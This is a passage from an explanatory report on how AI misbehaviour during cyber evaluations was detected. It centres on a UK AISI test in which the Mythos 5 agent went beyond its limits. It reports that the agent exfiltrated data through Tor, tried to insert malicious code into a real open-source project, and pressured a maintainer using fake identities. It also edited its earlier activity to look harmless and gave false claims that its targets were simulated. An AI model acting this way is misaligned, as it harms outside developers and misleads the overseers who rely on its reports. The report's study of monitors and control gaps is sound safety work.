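The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The figure of 9 runs in 43 may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would start this behaviour on its own.

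On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. The team found that the agent had tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and had used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it.

UK AISI ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun up to three days earlier. If it lasted three days before the alert and an hour afterwards, instant containment would have shortened it by just over 1 per cent, whereas earlier detection would have made a much bigger difference.

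The institute watched for unusual traffic across its systems, but no monitor checked whether the agents stayed within the limits of the exercise. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them to use it only for that. An agent that sent a deceptive message over an ordinary connection might not have triggered an alert.

The alert came from one machine, and staff then had to search the transcripts of all 122 runs, using automated scanning and expert review, to find out what else had happened. Public records alone could have misled them, because after someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In the four Anthropic break-ins, by contrast, Claude never tried to hide what it had done.

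A maintainer outside the institute rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped them.

A mistake in the prompt explains part of the behaviour, because in some runs it led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within its limits. But in other runs the agent exceeded those limits even though it had the instructions it needed.

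iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute then scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for incidents it might have missed. The institute also began building finer network controls and a monitor that can flag or block actions during an evaluation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the work on security and monitoring since July as extensive.

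Such a monitor may have trouble judging an agent's stated reasons. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated replications of the evaluation, Mythos 5 frequently justified its attacks with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. A monitor that checks whether an action is within the agreed limits doesn't need to decide whether the agent believes its own argument.

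### How the discoveries compare

| Incident | Signal | Delay | Who noticed | What was being monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations | Searches of old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure | At least 85 days for the earliest of the first three; at least six months for the fourth | Anthropic | Mostly samples of finished transcripts |
| False police tip | Anthropic's review of its models' behaviour | 81 days until the police knew | Anthropic | Probably only a sample of finished transcripts |
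| UK AISI's evaluation | Unusual network traffic | Up to about three days | UK AISI's security team | General network traffic, not the agents' actions |

UK AISI detected its agent's activity faster mainly because it had an automatic alert, while Anthropic found its break-ins only after another company's incident prompted it to look. UK AISI was also lucky that the agent used an unusual kind of connection. A monitor designed for each evaluation could have caught the activity earlier at both organisations.

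### Reduced safeguards and ordinary deployments

The cyber evaluations at both organisations, like OpenAI's exercise, ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, although the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents still had their safety training. The models were also asked to attack computers, which few ordinary agents have to do. A result such as 9 runs in 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary agent would misbehave.

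Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It tested the cyber classifiers that come with Claude Fable 5, a generally available model, and found that they would have blocked the three break-ins it studied in depth. This is good evidence that ordinary customers have protection the evaluations lacked, at least against attacks of this kind.

Some organisations do use Mythos 5 without those classifiers. iTnews reports that Anthropic offers it this way through an invitation-only programme for defensive security work. Anthropic has said it is preparing safety practices for these partners similar to those for outside evaluators. Until the partners have such monitoring, the evaluation incidents are more relevant to them than to most customers.

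Newer models may be safer, but they still took severely harmful actions in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real system.

Cyber classifiers also detect little harm that doesn't involve hacking. They flag activity such as writing malware, so they would probably miss a false tip to the police or an invoice agent changing bank details without confirmation.
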